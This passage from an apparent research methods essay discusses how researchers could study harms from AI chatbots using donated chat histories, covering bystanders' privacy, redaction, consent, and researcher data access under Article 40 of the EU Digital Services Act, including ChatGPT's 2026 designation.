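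Donated chat histories would cover phone use, which is missing from Chen and colleagues' data, because an account's history normally contains chats from both phones and computers. The history won't include chats that the person deleted or had with a different assistant, and it may leave out suggested questions that the person didn't click. A browser extension could record those suggestions on a computer, but not in a phone app. Some participants could provide both their history and extension data, so that researchers could check what the histories leave out.

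### The people who did not agree to take part

Chat histories contain private information about other people. A woman asking for advice may describe her sister's illness or paste in a message from her boss, and neither has agreed to take part in the study. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, an automatic system replaced names and places with general labels as soon as the files arrived. This helps, but *Remembering Is Not Enough* warns that a long history may still identify someone, and that a simulated user built from it may preserve recognisable parts of that person's life.

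Participants in *The Rise of AI Companions* could review and redact their chats on their own computers before sending them. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental cost of chatbots, participants ran a program that counted the queries in their ChatGPT history and reported only the totals, so the researchers never saw a conversation. A harm study could have a program grade the answers and report only the totals, but nobody could then check for false alarms. It might be better for participants to read the flagged passages, plus a few random ones, and share only those. Researchers should also record how much people removed, since people may be least willing to share the most harmful conversations.

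Replay raises another privacy problem because it can send private messages to a company that has never had them. Karnam and colleagues used an OpenAI model to label conversations that people had already had with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A study that replayed those conversations on a competitor's model would need separate permission. If researchers receive chats as people write them, they may see a suicide plan while there is still time to help, so the consent form has to explain what they would do.

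### Who can get the records?

The companies have the most complete records and can link them to survey answers, as OpenAI did in Phang and colleagues' study. Outside researchers mostly depend on volunteers for records, although European law is beginning to offer another way to get them.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One of its two routes, Article 40(12), gives researchers access to public data, which is of little use here because most chats are private. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that the data platforms supply under this rule differ from what ordinary users see, so participants' own records are worth collecting even when a company cooperates.

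Article 40(4) is more promising. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, it can cover internal documents and private data such as personalised recommendation histories. A national regulator must first approve, or "vet", the researchers. According to European Commission guidance (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" to society or companies' efforts to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge.

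This route opened in October 2025 and has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. A day later, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. The team waited about 80 working days and was then refused for failing five of the seven conditions. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process, so inexperience doesn't seem to fully explain the refusal.

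On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, attributes this slightly odd label to ChatGPT's search functions and to the Act's lack of a category for AI platforms.

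It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say the data-access rules will apply to the search function. It is unsettled whether those rules will also apply to ordinary chat, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Most of the conversations a harm study needs, about health, relationships or beliefs, may not involve web search.

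AI features inside other designated services may be easier to study. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation, made one of the first Article 40(4) requests about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. It asked how many people still visit websites after reading the summaries.

If an application about ChatGPT also takes 80 working days, researchers who apply in January are unlikely to have data before the middle of 2027. They might do better to request the results of OpenAI's own randomised tests of memory or suggested questions, along with rates of harmful answers by model version, rather than millions of private conversations. These data would reveal much less about individual users, and researchers could then use chat histories donated by volunteers to help check the company's figures.
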